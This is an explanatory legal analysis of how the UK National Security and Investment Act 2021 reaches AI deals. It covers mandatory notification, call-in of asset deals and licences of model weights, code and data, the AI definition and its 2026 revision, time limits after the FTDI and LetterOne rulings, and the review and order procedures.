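# Call-in powers, asset acquisitions and IP licensing under the UK National Security and Investment Act, as applied to AI

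## The Act's two routes: mandatory notification and call-in

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (NSI Act) lets UK ministers examine acquisitions of companies and assets that may harm national security, and impose conditions on them, block them or unwind them. It received Royal Assent on 29 April 2021 and came into full force on 4 January 2022, but it also applies to deals completed on or after 12 November 2020. It covers purchases and licences of assets such as source code, algorithms and data as well as company takeovers, so it can apply to an AI company or a university laboratory even when no shares are sold.

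Ministers previously relied on the Enterprise Act 2002, a merger-control statute. According to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *National Security and Investment Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021), they could normally intervene only where businesses merged and either the target had UK turnover above £70 million or the merger created or enlarged a share of at least 25% in the supply of a good or service. In 2018 the government cut the turnover threshold to £1 million for military and dual-use goods, computer processing units and quantum technology, and in July 2020 it did the same for AI, cryptographic authentication and advanced materials. Even the lower threshold could miss young technology firms, since a research spin-out may have no revenue and own little besides its code.

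The NSI Act has no such threshold. Its central concept is the trigger event, which occurs when someone gains control over a qualifying entity (a company, partnership, trust or other body) or a qualifying asset (land, moveable property, or an idea, information or technique with economic value) that has a sufficient link to the UK. Control of an asset means, roughly, a right to use it or to direct its use. *Check if you need to tell the government about an acquisition*, the UK government's main guidance for investors, does not include the target's turnover or the price among the conditions. Turnover helps determine whether acquisitions of some communications businesses must be notified, but it does not affect whether ministers can examine a deal.

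The Act also leaves "national security" undefined, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *The National Security and Investment Act*, so the term's practical meaning has to come from published policy and past decisions. *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict*, a September 2026 commentary by Dan Spacie for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank, finds three broad concerns in the government's record: disruption of critical infrastructure or dependency affecting it, damage to UK defence and intelligence capabilities and their supply chains, and transfers of capability that could help an adversary. An AI licence most obviously raises the concern about transfers, because the UK owner can keep its model and still give someone else a copy of the capability.

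The Act also applies to British buyers. The UK government's guidance on the sensitive areas, *National Security and Investment Act* (2024), describes the law as covering acquisitions "made by anyone". Spacie reports that acquirers associated with the UK were involved in 52% of the deals ministers called in during 2025–26.

### Who decides

The Act gives the decisions to "the Secretary of State". In practice they are made by the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister and coordinates government. Louise Haigh has held the post since 20 July 2026, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Ministerial Appointments* (2026).

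The Investment Security Unit (ISU), a team in the same department, runs the system. It receives notifications, consults other departments (such as the Ministry of Defence on defence cases) and assesses the risk for the minister. The work seems to have stayed there after the July change of ministers, since the Cabinet Office published the notice of a final order, a binding decision on a deal, in *Acquisition of a 100% shareholding in Truflo Marine Limited* (2026), on 15 October. Parties can approach the ISU before filing. The law firm Katten says in *National Security Meets Investment* that these discussions are non-binding and that the unit can give guidance when it is genuinely uncertain whether a deal needs a mandatory filing.

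### Mandatory notification

Some acquirers must obtain approval before they complete. The duty applies when the target is an entity that carries on a listed activity in the UK and the deal takes the acquirer's shares or votes across one of these lines:

- more than 25%
- more than 50%
- 75% or more

It also applies when the acquirer gains enough votes to pass or block any class of resolution governing the entity's affairs, whatever the percentage.

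A purchase of any size counts if it takes the investor's stake over a threshold. In an example from the UK government's guidance, an investor with 20% of a company buys another 10% and crosses the first threshold. Buying a further 10%, which takes the stake to 40%, would not usually count. Buying another 15% after that would, because it takes the stake above 50%.

The listed activities fall within 17 areas of the economy. Artificial intelligence is one of them, and an AI company may also fall within computing hardware, data infrastructure, advanced robotics, quantum technologies or cryptographic authentication. The others are defence, military and dual-use technology, civil nuclear, energy, transport, communications, space and satellite technology, synthetic biology, advanced materials, critical suppliers to government, and suppliers to the emergency services. The Notifiable Acquisition Regulations,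 made under the Act, define particular activities in each area, and the duty covers only entities that carry on those activities in the UK. An American company that only ships robot parts to British customers is outside the duty.

A buyer may have to notify a deal that looks remote from AI if the target sits above an AI developer in an ownership chain. Suppose a buyer takes 51% of a holding company, which owns 51% of a second company, which in turn owns 26% of an AI developer carrying on a listed activity. The buyer has indirectly gained control of the developer and must notify, even if neither company in between does any sensitive work. A group that moves a subsidiary from one of its holding companies to another may also have to notify, even though the ultimate owner stays the same.

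A notifiable deal that the parties complete without approval is void, meaning it has no legal effect. The acquirer may also face civil or criminal penalties. The parties can apply for retrospective validation, and the government then reviews the deal much as it would have beforehand.

### Call-in and voluntary notification

Acquirers do not have to notify the government of any other trigger event, including purchases of entities with no listed activity, stakes that give only "material influence" over a company's policy, and all asset acquisitions, however sensitive the asset.

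The minister can still issue a call-in notice for any of these deals, which opens a full assessment, if the minister reasonably suspects that a trigger event has created, or may create, a risk to national security. The deal may be complete, in progress or only in contemplation, and signed heads of terms will probably be enough to show that a deal is in contemplation. The minister can also call in deals that the parties have notified, but notification obliges the government to decide within a fixed period whether to do so.

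Early investors in AI start-ups often negotiate contractual vetoes over major decisions. The government considers that such vetoes are not normally voting rights and do not by themselves create a duty to notify. But they may still give the investor material influence, either in combination with other rights or occasionally alone, and ministers can then call the investment in.

Parties who want certainty can notify the government voluntarily. If the government clears the deal, it cannot examine that deal again unless someone gave it false or misleading information. A party that does not notify avoids the paperwork but risks a later call-in, in some cases years after completion. The Cabinet Office's *Investment screening powers protect national security and support growth* (2026) reports that 95.6% of reviewed notifications were cleared without further action.

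| | Mandatory notification | All other trigger events |
|---|---|---|
| Deals covered | Shares or votes crossing a set line, in an entity carrying on a listed activity in the UK | Other entity deals, material influence, and all asset deals |
| Duty before completion | Notify and wait for approval | None; the parties may notify voluntarily |
| Effect of completing without approval | The deal is void, and penalties may follow | The deal stands, but ministers may call it in |
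| AI example | Buying 30% of a UK developer of face-recognition software | Taking a licence to a model's source code |

The UK government's *Report on the National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2024), a statutory review of the regulations, counted 37 call-ins that began with voluntary notifications between January 2022 and March 2024, of which 24 concerned assets. Officials found another 14 deals through their own monitoring, including nine asset deals. The review acknowledged that its figures could not include acquisitions the government didn't know about. That gap may be large for asset deals, because nobody has to report them.

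### How the regulations define AI

The legal text is in Schedule 3 to the regulations, *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021). It starts broadly. Artificial intelligence is any technology that makes it possible to program or train a device or software to do three things together, with a specific objective in view:

- perceive its environment by using data
- interpret data through automated processing that aims to approximate cognitive abilities
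- make recommendations, predictions or decisions

Cognitive abilities include reasoning, perception, communication, learning, planning and problem solving. Most modern machine learning would meet this description.

The schedule then narrows. An entity falls within it only if it researches AI, or develops or produces goods, software or technology that use AI, and does so for at least one listed purpose. There are three:

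- the identification or tracking of objects, people or events
- advanced robotics
- cyber security, meaning the activities necessary to protect networks, information systems and the people who use or depend on them from cyber threats

A developer of general-purpose models may therefore fall outside the schedule. For example, a UK company might train a large language model to draft documents, answer questions and write ordinary software. The company researches AI, but none of those uses is a listed purpose, so on the wording of the schedule a buyer could acquire the whole company without a mandatory filing under the AI heading. However, the schedule sets no minimum share of the business that must serve a listed purpose, so a single product line that detects network intrusions, or a single research project on robot control, could bring the company within it. It is also unclear how far a developer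 can disclaim a purpose when it knows that customers use its model for cyber security. And the same company may carry on a listed activity in another area, such as data infrastructure or military and dual-use technology.

A buyer who misreads the schedule and submits a notifiable acquisition on the voluntary form loses time, because the government must reject the filing.

Ministers can call in a purchase of the language-model company's shares even if the company falls outside Schedule 3. If the company sells or licenses its model weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves), its training code or its data, the deal needs no filing, whether or not the schedule covers the company, but ministers can call it in if it meets the Act's tests for assets.

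### The 2026 revision

The government has decided to rewrite the AI schedule. From 22 July to 14 October 2025, it consulted on changes to the regulations, which it had not amended since January 2022. It published its decisions on 12 March 2026 in *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026).

The consultation draft took businesses that merely use off-the-shelf AI as an internal tool out of scope, but brought in the development of AI systems where the work leads to technology that is not available to consumers, creates or improves AI capabilities, or speeds up computation. Of the 41 respondents, 25 commented on AI. They broadly welcomed the changes, but some thought the draft would still catch routine, low-risk business. Some wanted a threshold based on computing power. Others asked for an exemption for users of licensed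 third-party AI, for a test that would disregard minor technical alterations, or for the part on testing to cover only sensitive work such as safety and security testing of frontier models.

In response, the government said it would leave out businesses that only use AI licensed from another company, or that use AI systems not available to consumers for everyday work. It would also leave out certain modifications and tests that companies carry out in ordinary AI deployment. It said it would also limit the main condition to entities that "create or modify the AI systems themselves", and reconsider which kinds of testing bear directly on national security. The announced changes do not include a computing-power threshold.

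Most companies that only use AI should drop out of mandatory notification, but makers of general-purpose models could be brought in. If the final text keeps the language about creating or improving AI capabilities and does not tie it to the three existing purposes, a buyer of a language-model developer would probably have to notify.

Other parts of the revision affect the supply chain for AI. A new semiconductors schedule will absorb the computing hardware schedule and the chip-related parts of advanced materials, and will add advanced packaging and more of the design process for processors and memory chips. The government declined to narrow it, reasoning that semiconductors are dual-use and that many other critical technologies depend on them. The data infrastructure schedule will extend to all third-party-operated data centres and to certain cloud and managed service providers. Critical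 minerals and water will each have their own schedule. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) reported that the government's estimate of the overall effect ranged from about 35 more notifications a year to about 10 fewer.

These changes need secondary legislation, meaning regulations that a minister lays before Parliament. In March the Cabinet Office's *Updates to the National Security and Investment Act* (2026), a written statement to Parliament, promised the regulations "in due course", while the UK government's *Greater certainty for British businesses as national security investment rules refined* said they would come later in the year and confirmed that the current rules would remain in force until then. On 28 September 2026 Spacie still described the update as subject to secondary legislation. The 2021 definition therefore still applied in early autumn, and a buyer signing after that date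 has to check whether new regulations have come into force.

### Why the definition matters to asset deals

The AI definition has no direct legal effect on an asset deal, but it affects the likelihood of a call-in. Under the *National Security and Investment Act 2021*, a minister may issue a call-in notice only after publishing a statement of how ministers expect to use the power, and must have regard to that statement each time. The current version, known as the section 3 statement, is the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2024), dated 21 May 2024.

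The law firm CMS, in *UK Government publishes key updates to NSI Act guidance*, explains that under the statement ministers are more likely to regard an asset as high risk, and to call in the deal, if someone uses the asset in connection with an activity listed in the 17 areas or a closely linked one. A licence of software that tracks people across camera feeds clearly fits this description, since tracking people is a listed purpose. A licence of general-purpose model weights is harder to classify. The licensor may have no listed purpose, but a licensee could adapt the weights for cyber security or robotics, and "closely linked" is broad enough to cover that. If the revised schedule includes the makers of such models, their weights and training code will be much more clearly connected to a listed activity, and ministers will have more reason to examine a licence even though it will still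 require no filing.

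## When AI software, data and licences count as acquisitions

Ministers can call in an asset deal only if it is a trigger event under the Act. A deal is a trigger event if the acquirer gains control of a qualifying asset that has a link to the UK, unless a narrow exception for private individuals applies. What the parties call the contract does not matter.

### Qualifying assets and the link to the UK

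An AI deal will usually concern ideas, information or techniques with economic value, rather than land or equipment. The examples in section 7 of the Act are trade secrets, databases, source code, algorithms, formulae, designs, software, and plans, drawings and specifications. Model weights are not listed, but the list is only illustrative, and weights are plainly information with economic value. A training dataset is a database, and an unpublished training method is a technique and probably a trade secret.

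In the UK government's guidance for universities, qualifying assets also include patents, intellectual property that a collaboration has yet to produce, and licences to use assets, even non-commercial or research-only ones. Code that a laboratory lends to a partner for free is therefore still a qualifying asset.

Code, data and weights qualify only if someone uses them in connection with activities carried on in the UK, or with the supply of goods or services to people in the UK. This applies even when a British company owns them and keeps them on a server in London. Equipment located abroad has to meet the same condition, while equipment in the UK qualifies because of its location. The UK government's guidance on deals outside the UK, *How the National Security and Investment Act could affect people or acquisitions*, explains that it does not matter who carries on the UK activity or where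 they are based.

This wording could cover a licence between two American companies. Suppose one has no British office but sells access to its model to British customers. It uses the model's weights to supply a service to people in the UK, so licensing those weights to the other company could be a trigger event. The guidance does not give this example, but it follows from the text. Ministers might still choose not to intervene. In one official hypothetical, an overseas company supplies sensitive UK facilities from abroad, and the government clears both the purchase of its shares and a licence to its services because the company's links to the UK are too limited to justify conditions.

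The guidance is inconsistent about whether an asset qualifies because it came from the UK. It says an asset does not qualify just because a previous owner brought it from the UK. Yet in an example about a merger with a foreign company, it treats intellectual property as qualifying because it "originated from a UK-based company". The Act's test depends on how an asset is used rather than where it came from, so the example is probably right only if the British company still uses the technology. A British developer that sold an abandoned model abroad could argue that the weights no longer qualified, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

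### Control of an asset

Under section 9, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right or interest in it, or in relation to it, that enables the person to:

- use the asset, or use it to a greater extent than before
- direct or control how the asset is used, or do so to a greater extent than before

"Use" includes exploiting, altering, manipulating, disposing of or destroying an asset. The Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy explains in its notes to the Act that any right or interest, including a part-share, counts if it has one of these effects. Under the UK government's general guidance, a company that signs a contract to use a manufacturer's equipment has made a qualifying acquisition, just as if it had bought the equipment.

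A licence can therefore be an acquisition even though ownership does not change. Signing gives the licensee a right to run the model that it did not have before, and the test in section 9 depends only on what the acquirer gains. The licensee gains control in the Act's sense even if the owner keeps the copyright, its own copy of the weights and all its other customers.

The words "to a greater extent" in section 9 mean that changes to existing licences can also count as acquisitions. A licensee that may only test a model internally gains further control if the owner later lets it build the model into products, fine-tune the weights or grant sublicences. Each of these changes can be a new trigger event. The general guidance also warns that if a deal changes after the government has reviewed it, the clearance may not cover the new version. A renewal on identical terms, signed before the old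 licence runs out, probably gives the licensee no further control. However, section 9 sets no minimum increase in control, unlike the rules on shares, which use percentage thresholds, so even an amendment that adds one subsidiary as a permitted user could technically count.

Under section 12, an agreement that lets someone acquire control later does not necessarily mean that an acquisition is already in contemplation. In one of the university examples, a company has an option to take a non-exclusive licence of the results of a joint project, and the government can call in the licence once the company exercises the option. But if a sponsor is entitled from the start to everything a project produces, the government regards the agreement itself as a contemplated acquisition, even though the intellectual property does not exist yet. It takes the same view when a foreign company funds a PhD and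 receives all the resulting intellectual property.

### The exception for private individuals

Section 11 excludes acquisitions by an individual for purposes wholly or mainly outside that person's trade, business or craft. A hobbyist who licenses a model for home use therefore does not gain control of it under the Act. The exception does not cover companies or universities, which are not individuals, or a freelancer who licenses the model for client work.

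The exception does not apply to land or to assets on certain export control lists, so an individual who acquires listed software for private purposes can still make a qualifying acquisition. In the July 2023 text of the Act, these lists included the military and dual-use schedules of the Export Control Order 2008 and the dual-use list in Annex I to Regulation 428/2009. Dual-use items have both civilian and military uses.

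### Sales, licences, datasets and joint ventures

The Act and the official guidance settle the basic position for many AI deals, but some of the detail is a matter of inference.

| Deal | Settled by the Act or guidance | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment of source code | The buyer gains the right to use, alter and dispose of the code, and so gains control | Weights and training tools sold with the code count in the same way |
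| Exclusive licence of model weights | An exclusive licence of intellectual property can give control | If the licensee can also stop the owner from using the weights, it directs their use as well |
| Non-exclusive licence of model weights | A non-exclusive licence can give control too | Each new licensee makes a separate acquisition |
| Access to a dataset | A database can be a qualifying asset, and a right to use it is enough | Running queries inside the owner's secure system probably counts, since no copy has to change hands |
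| Joint venture | Transferring or sharing existing intellectual property can be an acquisition | An agreement merely to explore a project, with no rights over code, data or equipment, probably does not count yet |

Universities have no general exemption from the Act. In its guidance for them, the government counts as acquisitions both a university's licence to its own spin-out company and an agreement giving an institution with foreign military ties access to another institution's existing intellectual property. Public funding does not exempt a project. Donations are not covered, because the donor gains no control.

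The university guidance does not deal with published research. Someone who reads a paper acquires no right from its author, so reading alone probably falls outside section 9. But a company that takes a licence of a patent on the published method gains a right to use that method, however widely the paper has circulated.

The Act can also apply when British companies invest abroad. The guidance on overseas deals gives the example of a British company that sets up a joint venture with a foreign business with no UK presence, giving the foreign partner access to sensitive intellectual property and expertise. The government could call in that transfer. The government added the passage on outward investment in 2024. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *UK Government Publishes Updated Guidance*, describes it as a clarification of the existing position rather than a new restriction.

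### API access, open weights and hiring deals

Many customers use a model through an application programming interface (API), sending requests to the developer's servers and paying for the answers without ever holding the weights. It is uncertain whether they gain control of the model. A paid contract arguably gives them a right in relation to the software, and they are in some sense using it. But section 7 distinguishes between an asset and the services supplied with it, and on that distinction the developer uses the model while the customer only receives a service. This seems the better reading for ordinary API access, though it is open to doubt because, in the hypothetical about the overseas supplier, the government refers to a share purchase and a licence to use the supplier's services together as "the acquisitions".

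The more a customer receives beyond the model's answers, the stronger the case that it has gained control. A customer that can fine-tune its own version of the model has a right to alter that version, which is a form of use. If the developer installs the weights on the customer's own machines, the arrangement is a licence of the weights, even if the contract describes it as a service.

The Act is hard to apply to open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. The licence gives each downloader a right to use the weights, and people in the UK are almost certain to be using any popular model. Read literally, section 9 covers every business that downloads one. But ministers must give a call-in notice to the acquirer, whose identity may be unknown, and stopping one acquirer would achieve little while everyone else could download the same file. The Act is easier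 to apply to early access. If a developer gives one partner the weights before publishing them, that is an ordinary licence, and ministers could call it in.

In some AI deals, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires most of its researchers, but does not buy the start-up. The licence is a trigger event if it meets the usual test. Hiring the researchers is not in itself a trigger event, since a person is neither a qualifying entity nor an asset. It is harder to say whether what they know counts, because know-how can be information with economic value, and ministers made final orders in 2026 on two deals that expressly included it. The Cabinet Office's *Acquisition of patent applications and associated know-how for intellectual property* (2026) records a transfer of chip-making technology from the University of Birmingham, and its *Acquisition by Simcomm Science & Technology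 Co., Limited* (2026) records a deal over rights to mobile radio technology.

If the start-up releases its former staff from their duties of confidence, or agrees to hand over internal documentation, the hiring company probably acquires a right in relation to the start-up's know-how. It might also gain material influence over what remains of the start-up, for example if the licence fee becomes the start-up's main income. That would be a separate trigger event, concerning the entity rather than its assets.

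### Target, acquirer and control risk

Ministers can call in an acquisition that meets the legal test only if they also reasonably suspect a risk to national security. The UK government's section 3 statement sets out three factors they will consider.

Target risk concerns what the asset does and what someone could do with it, so possible uses in a listed activity count as well as actual ones.

Acquirer risk concerns who is gaining control. Ministers consider the acquirer's past behaviour, intentions, existing technology, earlier acquisitions, source of money and ties to hostile states or organisations. They do not judge solely by country of origin or regard state-owned investors as inherently risky. A British buyer can also raise concerns, for instance through poor information security.

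Control risk concerns how much control the acquirer gains. It counts for less when the target or the acquirer poses little risk.

The statement's Example 2 applies these factors to an AI licence. A university agrees to license intellectual property from new research on AI in robotics to a large logistics company, which wants it for automated warehouses. An investment firm owns a minority stake in the company, and the law of the firm's home country gives its government access to private-sector data. The university notifies the deal voluntarily.

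The deal would normally meet the legal test. Research results are a qualifying asset, the university presumably uses them in its work in the UK, the licence lets the company use them, and the company is not a private individual. The government finds possible target risk because the technology could have both military and civilian uses, even though the company only wants to run warehouses. It finds possible acquirer risk because the minority shareholders may be able to see operational data and might have to pass it to their government. It considers control risk likely because the company acquires the intellectual property in full on the first day. The government concludes that a call-in is "possible".

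Much of this assessment depends on the licence terms. The example involves a licence, but the risk is assessed as if all the intellectual property were being transferred. If the university granted a non-exclusive licence for warehouse use only, the deal would still be an acquisition, but the control risk should be lower. A contract that kept technical data away from the shareholders would reduce the acquirer risk. No contract term would remove the technology's possible military uses.

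In Example 4, an acquirer wants the right to access and use source code in programs that UK air traffic controllers use. The acquirer has known ties to a country that has shown hostile intentions towards the UK and can compel companies to share information with its security service. The government rates the target risk as high because the code could reveal weaknesses in the programs, and it also rates the acquirer risk as high. It notes that the acquirer would not have full control, because it would not fully own the code, but still considers a call-in "likely".

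The government is more likely to intervene in Example 4 than in Example 2, even though the acquirer gets less control than the logistics company does. If a hostile party could use what it learns from the code to cause harm, access alone may be enough. The same risk would arise if an AI developer kept ownership of its weights but let a licensee inspect them.

The guidance on overseas deals describes a similar case. A multinational plans to license its software more widely, and a British company already relies on the software in a sensitive sector. The government allows the licences on condition that the new licensees cannot see the source code. For AI, the equivalent would be letting customers run a model without giving them the weights or the training code.

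### Ordinary software licences

Critics can fairly object that section 9 catches ordinary commerce. A company that buys a licence for accounting software gains a right to use software that people in the UK also use. The Act sets no minimum price and does not exempt standard products, so the purchase appears to be a trigger event. The same reasoning applies to a company that rents computing equipment for an afternoon.

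In the statement, the government expects "only rarely" to call in assets that have no connection with listed or closely linked activities and raise none of its other stated concerns, such as land near sensitive sites. The guidance on overseas deals goes further and describes investigations of asset acquisitions in general as likely to be rare. The record supports this. The government's 2024 review counted 33 asset call-ins in just over two years, a tiny number compared with all the software licences that British businesses sign. The Cabinet Office's high overall clearance rate is weaker evidence, because it includes company takeovers as well as licences and covers only deals that were notified, whether voluntarily or because they had to be.

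The statement's assurance that asset acquisitions will rarely be called in is enough for accounting software, where no minister could reasonably suspect a threat to national security. It is less reassuring for AI companies because it does not cover assets that could be used in a listed activity, as many advanced models could. Section 1 also provides that nothing in the statement limits ministers' power to call in a deal.

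The UK government's planned exclusion for users of licensed third-party AI may help slightly, because a business that licenses a finished model only to use it would have a weaker connection to a listed activity. Section 9 would still cover its licence. Ministers could give such customers more certainty by using their section 11 power to exempt further kinds of asset deal. They could also make the rules stricter, since section 6 lets them require notification of specified asset acquisitions by regulation.

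### Export controls

When ministers decide whether to call in an asset deal, they consider whether the asset is subject to export controls. Such controls suggest that the technology is sensitive. Ministers also take account of any licence issued by the Export Control Joint Unit (ECJU), which runs the UK's licensing system for exports of military and dual-use items. A licence may reassure them because other officials have already examined the transfer, but ministers can still call in the deal.

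According to the university guidance, an export licence does not exempt an acquisition from the NSI Act, and clearance under the Act does not remove the need for an export licence. If one British company licenses a model to another and nothing leaves the country, there may be nothing for the ECJU to license, but the deal can still be a trigger event. Ministers can also be concerned about technology that is not on a control list. In Example 2, the government relies on what the robotics research could be used for and does not mention a listing.

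A company sending sensitive AI technology abroad may therefore have to deal with both the ECJU and the ISU. *UK investment screening* (2026), by the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner, reports that the ISU moved from the Cabinet Office to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in July 2026, so the deciding minister may also have changed. The Cabinet Office was still publishing notices of final orders in November, but its name on a notice does not show which department handled the case.

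## Time limits, review and orders, before and after completion

Under the Act, a minister who "reasonably suspects" a risk to national security can call in an AI licence. The minister needs some objective basis for the suspicion but does not have to show that harm is probable or that anyone has misused the technology. To impose conditions later, the minister must meet a higher standard and be satisfied on the balance of probabilities that the risk exists.

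### Time limits for calling in a deal

Ministers can call in a deal at any time while it is in progress. Once it is complete, they must give a call-in notice within six months of becoming aware of the trigger event and within five years of the event itself. Each period includes the day on which it starts. Ministers can normally give only one call-in notice for each trigger event.

Suppose a licence of model weights takes effect on 10 March 2025. If the minister becomes aware of it on 1 September 2026, the last day for a call-in notice is 28 February 2027. If the minister learns of it only in January 2030, the six-month period would run into July, but the five-year limit ends the power on 9 March 2030.

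The date of the trigger event may be unclear. A licensee might gain the right to use a model on signing but receive the weights three weeks later. If an event takes place over several days, or on an uncertain day within that period, section 12 treats it as happening on the last day. A cautious licensee would therefore count the time limits from delivery.

For deals completed between 12 November 2020 and 3 January 2022, the five years run from 4 January 2022, when the Act came into full force, so the power to call them in ends after 3 January 2027. In December 2026, ministers could still call in a university's licence from early 2021, but only for a few more weeks. If they already knew about the licence before the Act came into force, their power to call it in ended in July 2022.

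The five-year limit does not apply to a notifiable acquisition that is void for lack of approval, but the minister must still call it in or validate it within six months of becoming aware of it. This exception does not currently affect asset deals, because none are notifiable.

The other exception applies when false or misleading information materially affected a decision. The minister can then reconsider and revoke the decision. The usual time limits no longer apply, and the minister has six months from discovering the problem to give a call-in notice. Section 22 does not require dishonesty, so an innocent mistake in a notification could be enough.

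### FTDI and the meaning of awareness

The six-month limit depends on whose knowledge counts as the minister's. The leading decision is the High Court's *FTDI Holding Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025). Future Technology Devices International (FTDI) is a UK company that designs chips and software for USB connections. On 7 December 2021, four weeks before the Act came into force, FTDI Holding bought 80.2% of FTDI's shares. FTDI Holding was also a UK company, but it belonged to five Chinese funds whose general partner was JAC Capital, a Chinese state-backed private equity company.

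Officials came across this purchase in 2022 while investigating a different one. That August, the ISU opened a case on a possible acquisition of FTDI by another Chinese company, Electric Connector Technology. The caseworker checked the public company register, which showed that FTDI Holding had held at least 75% of the shares since 7 December 2021. An official in the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport also read Chinese press reports of the 2021 purchase. Neither considered whether it might matter under the Act. FTDI told the ISU in November 2022 that the Electric Connector deal had failed, and the ISU closed the case after receiving confirmation in December.

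The ISU's director learned of the 2021 purchase on 23 May 2023. The ISU emailed the call-in notice on 22 November 2023, the last day of the six-month time limit. On 5 November 2024, the minister ordered FTDI Holding to sell its entire stake.

The order named two risks: the transfer of British chip technology to China, and the use of FTDI's ownership to disrupt critical infrastructure containing its products. Yet the ISU had advised the minister that an order would be neither necessary nor proportionate for the technology risk, and had recommended the sale solely because of the infrastructure risk. The order did not disclose this, and a year after the judgment, *Willow gains conditional UK security clearance to buy Future Technology* (Menon, 2026) still described the forced sale as an effort to protect intellectual property. The list of risks in an order therefore does not reliably show which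 of them led ministers to act.

FTDI Holding argued in court that officials had known in 2022 about its purchase, so the call-in came too late. The government replied that only the minister's personal knowledge counted, which would have started the six-month limit in November 2023. The court rejected the government's argument and held that what ISU officials know counts, even if the official is a caseworker, but what other departments know counts only if they pass it to the ISU.

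FTDI Holding still lost, because the court held that "awareness" requires someone in the ISU to know that a trigger event has happened and to realise that it may need investigation under the Act. Having the facts on file is not enough. The judge reasoned that trigger events are defined so widely that officials will know of a very large number, nearly all harmless. If knowing about an event were enough to start the six months, the power to intervene could expire before anyone had noticed a risk.

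The ruling arguably gives the government more time to act when its officials are inattentive. Parties cannot easily rely on the six-month limit, because they cannot see when an official makes the connection. A press release about an AI licence probably does not start the period, and on the court's reasoning, neither does an export licence application that never reaches the ISU. A letter to the ISU describing the licence and explaining why it might be sensitive would be much stronger evidence of awareness, although the court did not have to consider that situation.

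No appeal seems to have followed, and FTDI Holding found a buyer, Willow Vision. That sale needed its own order. According to the notice in the UK government's *Acquisition of an 80.2% shareholding in Future Technology Devices International Limited* (2026), the minister approved the sale from 1 July 2026, subject to requirements on payments, communications between the parties and FTDI's activities after completion. The stated concern was that someone could use FTDI's past ownership to threaten critical infrastructure. The order binds FTDI, the buyer and also the seller, FTDI Holding, more than four years after the original purchase. The Cabinet Office had published a variation of the order by 5 August.

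### When ministers judge the risk

Under the UK government's section 3 statement, ministers deciding whether to call in a completed deal assess the risk at the time of their decision, not when the deal was made. A licence that looked harmless when it was signed can therefore lead to intervention later.

The government's view of a deal can change after completion, as the Court of Appeal's *L1T FM Holdings Limited, R (on the application of) v Chancellor* (2025) shows. In December 2020 a senior official told LetterOne, an investment group whose ultimate owners were Russian nationals, that she "could not imagine" the minister calling in its planned purchase of a British broadband start-up, later called Upp. LetterOne bought the company the following month. Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical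 authority on cyber security, described how the owners' influence could create a risk, and in May the minister called in the deal. LetterOne accepted in the appeal that the official's remark had not entitled it to expect otherwise.

With AI, the technology can change as well as the politics. Suppose a developer licenses a model for route planning in 2025, and in 2028 researchers discover that the same weights, after some further training, can find serious flaws in software. Ministers could take into account that discovery, a new shareholder in the licensee, or the licensee's move into military work.

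The risk must still come from the acquisition. That connection is clear if the licensee obtained the dangerous capability with the original weights, but weaker if it developed the capability through its own research or could have downloaded an equally capable model for free. The risk can also fall over time, since a model that was advanced in 2025 may be far behind freely available ones by 2029. If the developer later supplies a more capable version, acquiring the right to use it may be a separate trigger event with its own five-year limit.

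### Review periods

A review can pass through several stages, with a higher legal standard at the later ones.

| Stage | Length | What the minister needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of a notification | "As soon as reasonably practicable" | A notice that meets the requirements and has enough information |
| Initial review | 30 working days from acceptance | Reasonable suspicion of a risk, to call in the deal |
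| Assessment after call-in | 30 working days | No further test |
| Additional period | 45 working days | Reasonable belief that there is a risk, and a need for more time |
| Voluntary period | As agreed in writing with the acquirer | Satisfaction on the balance of probabilities that there is a risk, and a need for time to consider an order |

The fixed periods total 105 working days, or about five months. If ministers call in a deal that nobody notified, the process starts with the assessment.

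The ISU can demand documents through an information notice or require a witness to attend and give evidence. During an assessment, either step pauses the time limit from the day the ISU tells the parties about it until the ISU confirms that the recipient has complied or that the deadline for complying has passed. The Act does not provide for such pauses during the initial review, so officials have an incentive to reject a notification that lacks detail at the start.

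These pauses and extensions can make a review much longer than the basic timetable. In FTDI's case, 75 working days from the call-in would have ended in early March 2024, but the final order came eight months later. An extension beyond the additional period needs only the acquirer's agreement, so a university licensing out its research could not block one.

### Interim and final orders

During an assessment, the minister can make an interim order to prevent or reverse any action by the parties that might frustrate the eventual decision. The minister made one against FTDI and its owner in May 2024. In an AI case, an interim order might forbid a developer to hand over model weights or a licensee to copy them. Timing matters more in such a case than in a share purchase, because a buyer can resell shares, but officials cannot easily check that a licensee has deleted every copy of a file.

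At the end of the assessment, the minister must either clear the deal through a final notification or make a final order. Before making an order, the minister must consider any representations from the parties, and the order must be necessary and proportionate to the risk. The order can allow the deal on conditions, prohibit it or unwind it. It can also forbid people to disclose its contents and appoint someone to supervise compliance. FTDI Holding, for example, had to submit a plan for selling its shares, and its order provided for one trustee to monitor compliance and another to handle the sale.

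Outside the UK, an order can control the conduct only of UK nationals, UK residents, bodies formed under UK law and people carrying on business in the UK. If a British developer has already sent its weights to a foreign licensee with no British business, an order could require the developer to end the licence or stop supplying updates, but it could not directly control what the licensee does overseas with the copy it already has.

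The minister must publish a notice of every final order, though the notice can leave out commercially sensitive or security-sensitive details. Other decisions are not public, so the law firm Goodwin's *UK National Security and Investment Regime* (2026) describes the process as a "black box". The minister must keep orders under review, and anyone bound by an order can ask the minister to change it.

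### Penalties

Failing to notify an asset deal is not an offence. A person can be penalised for completing a notifiable acquisition without approval, breaching an order or obstructing the government's information-gathering.

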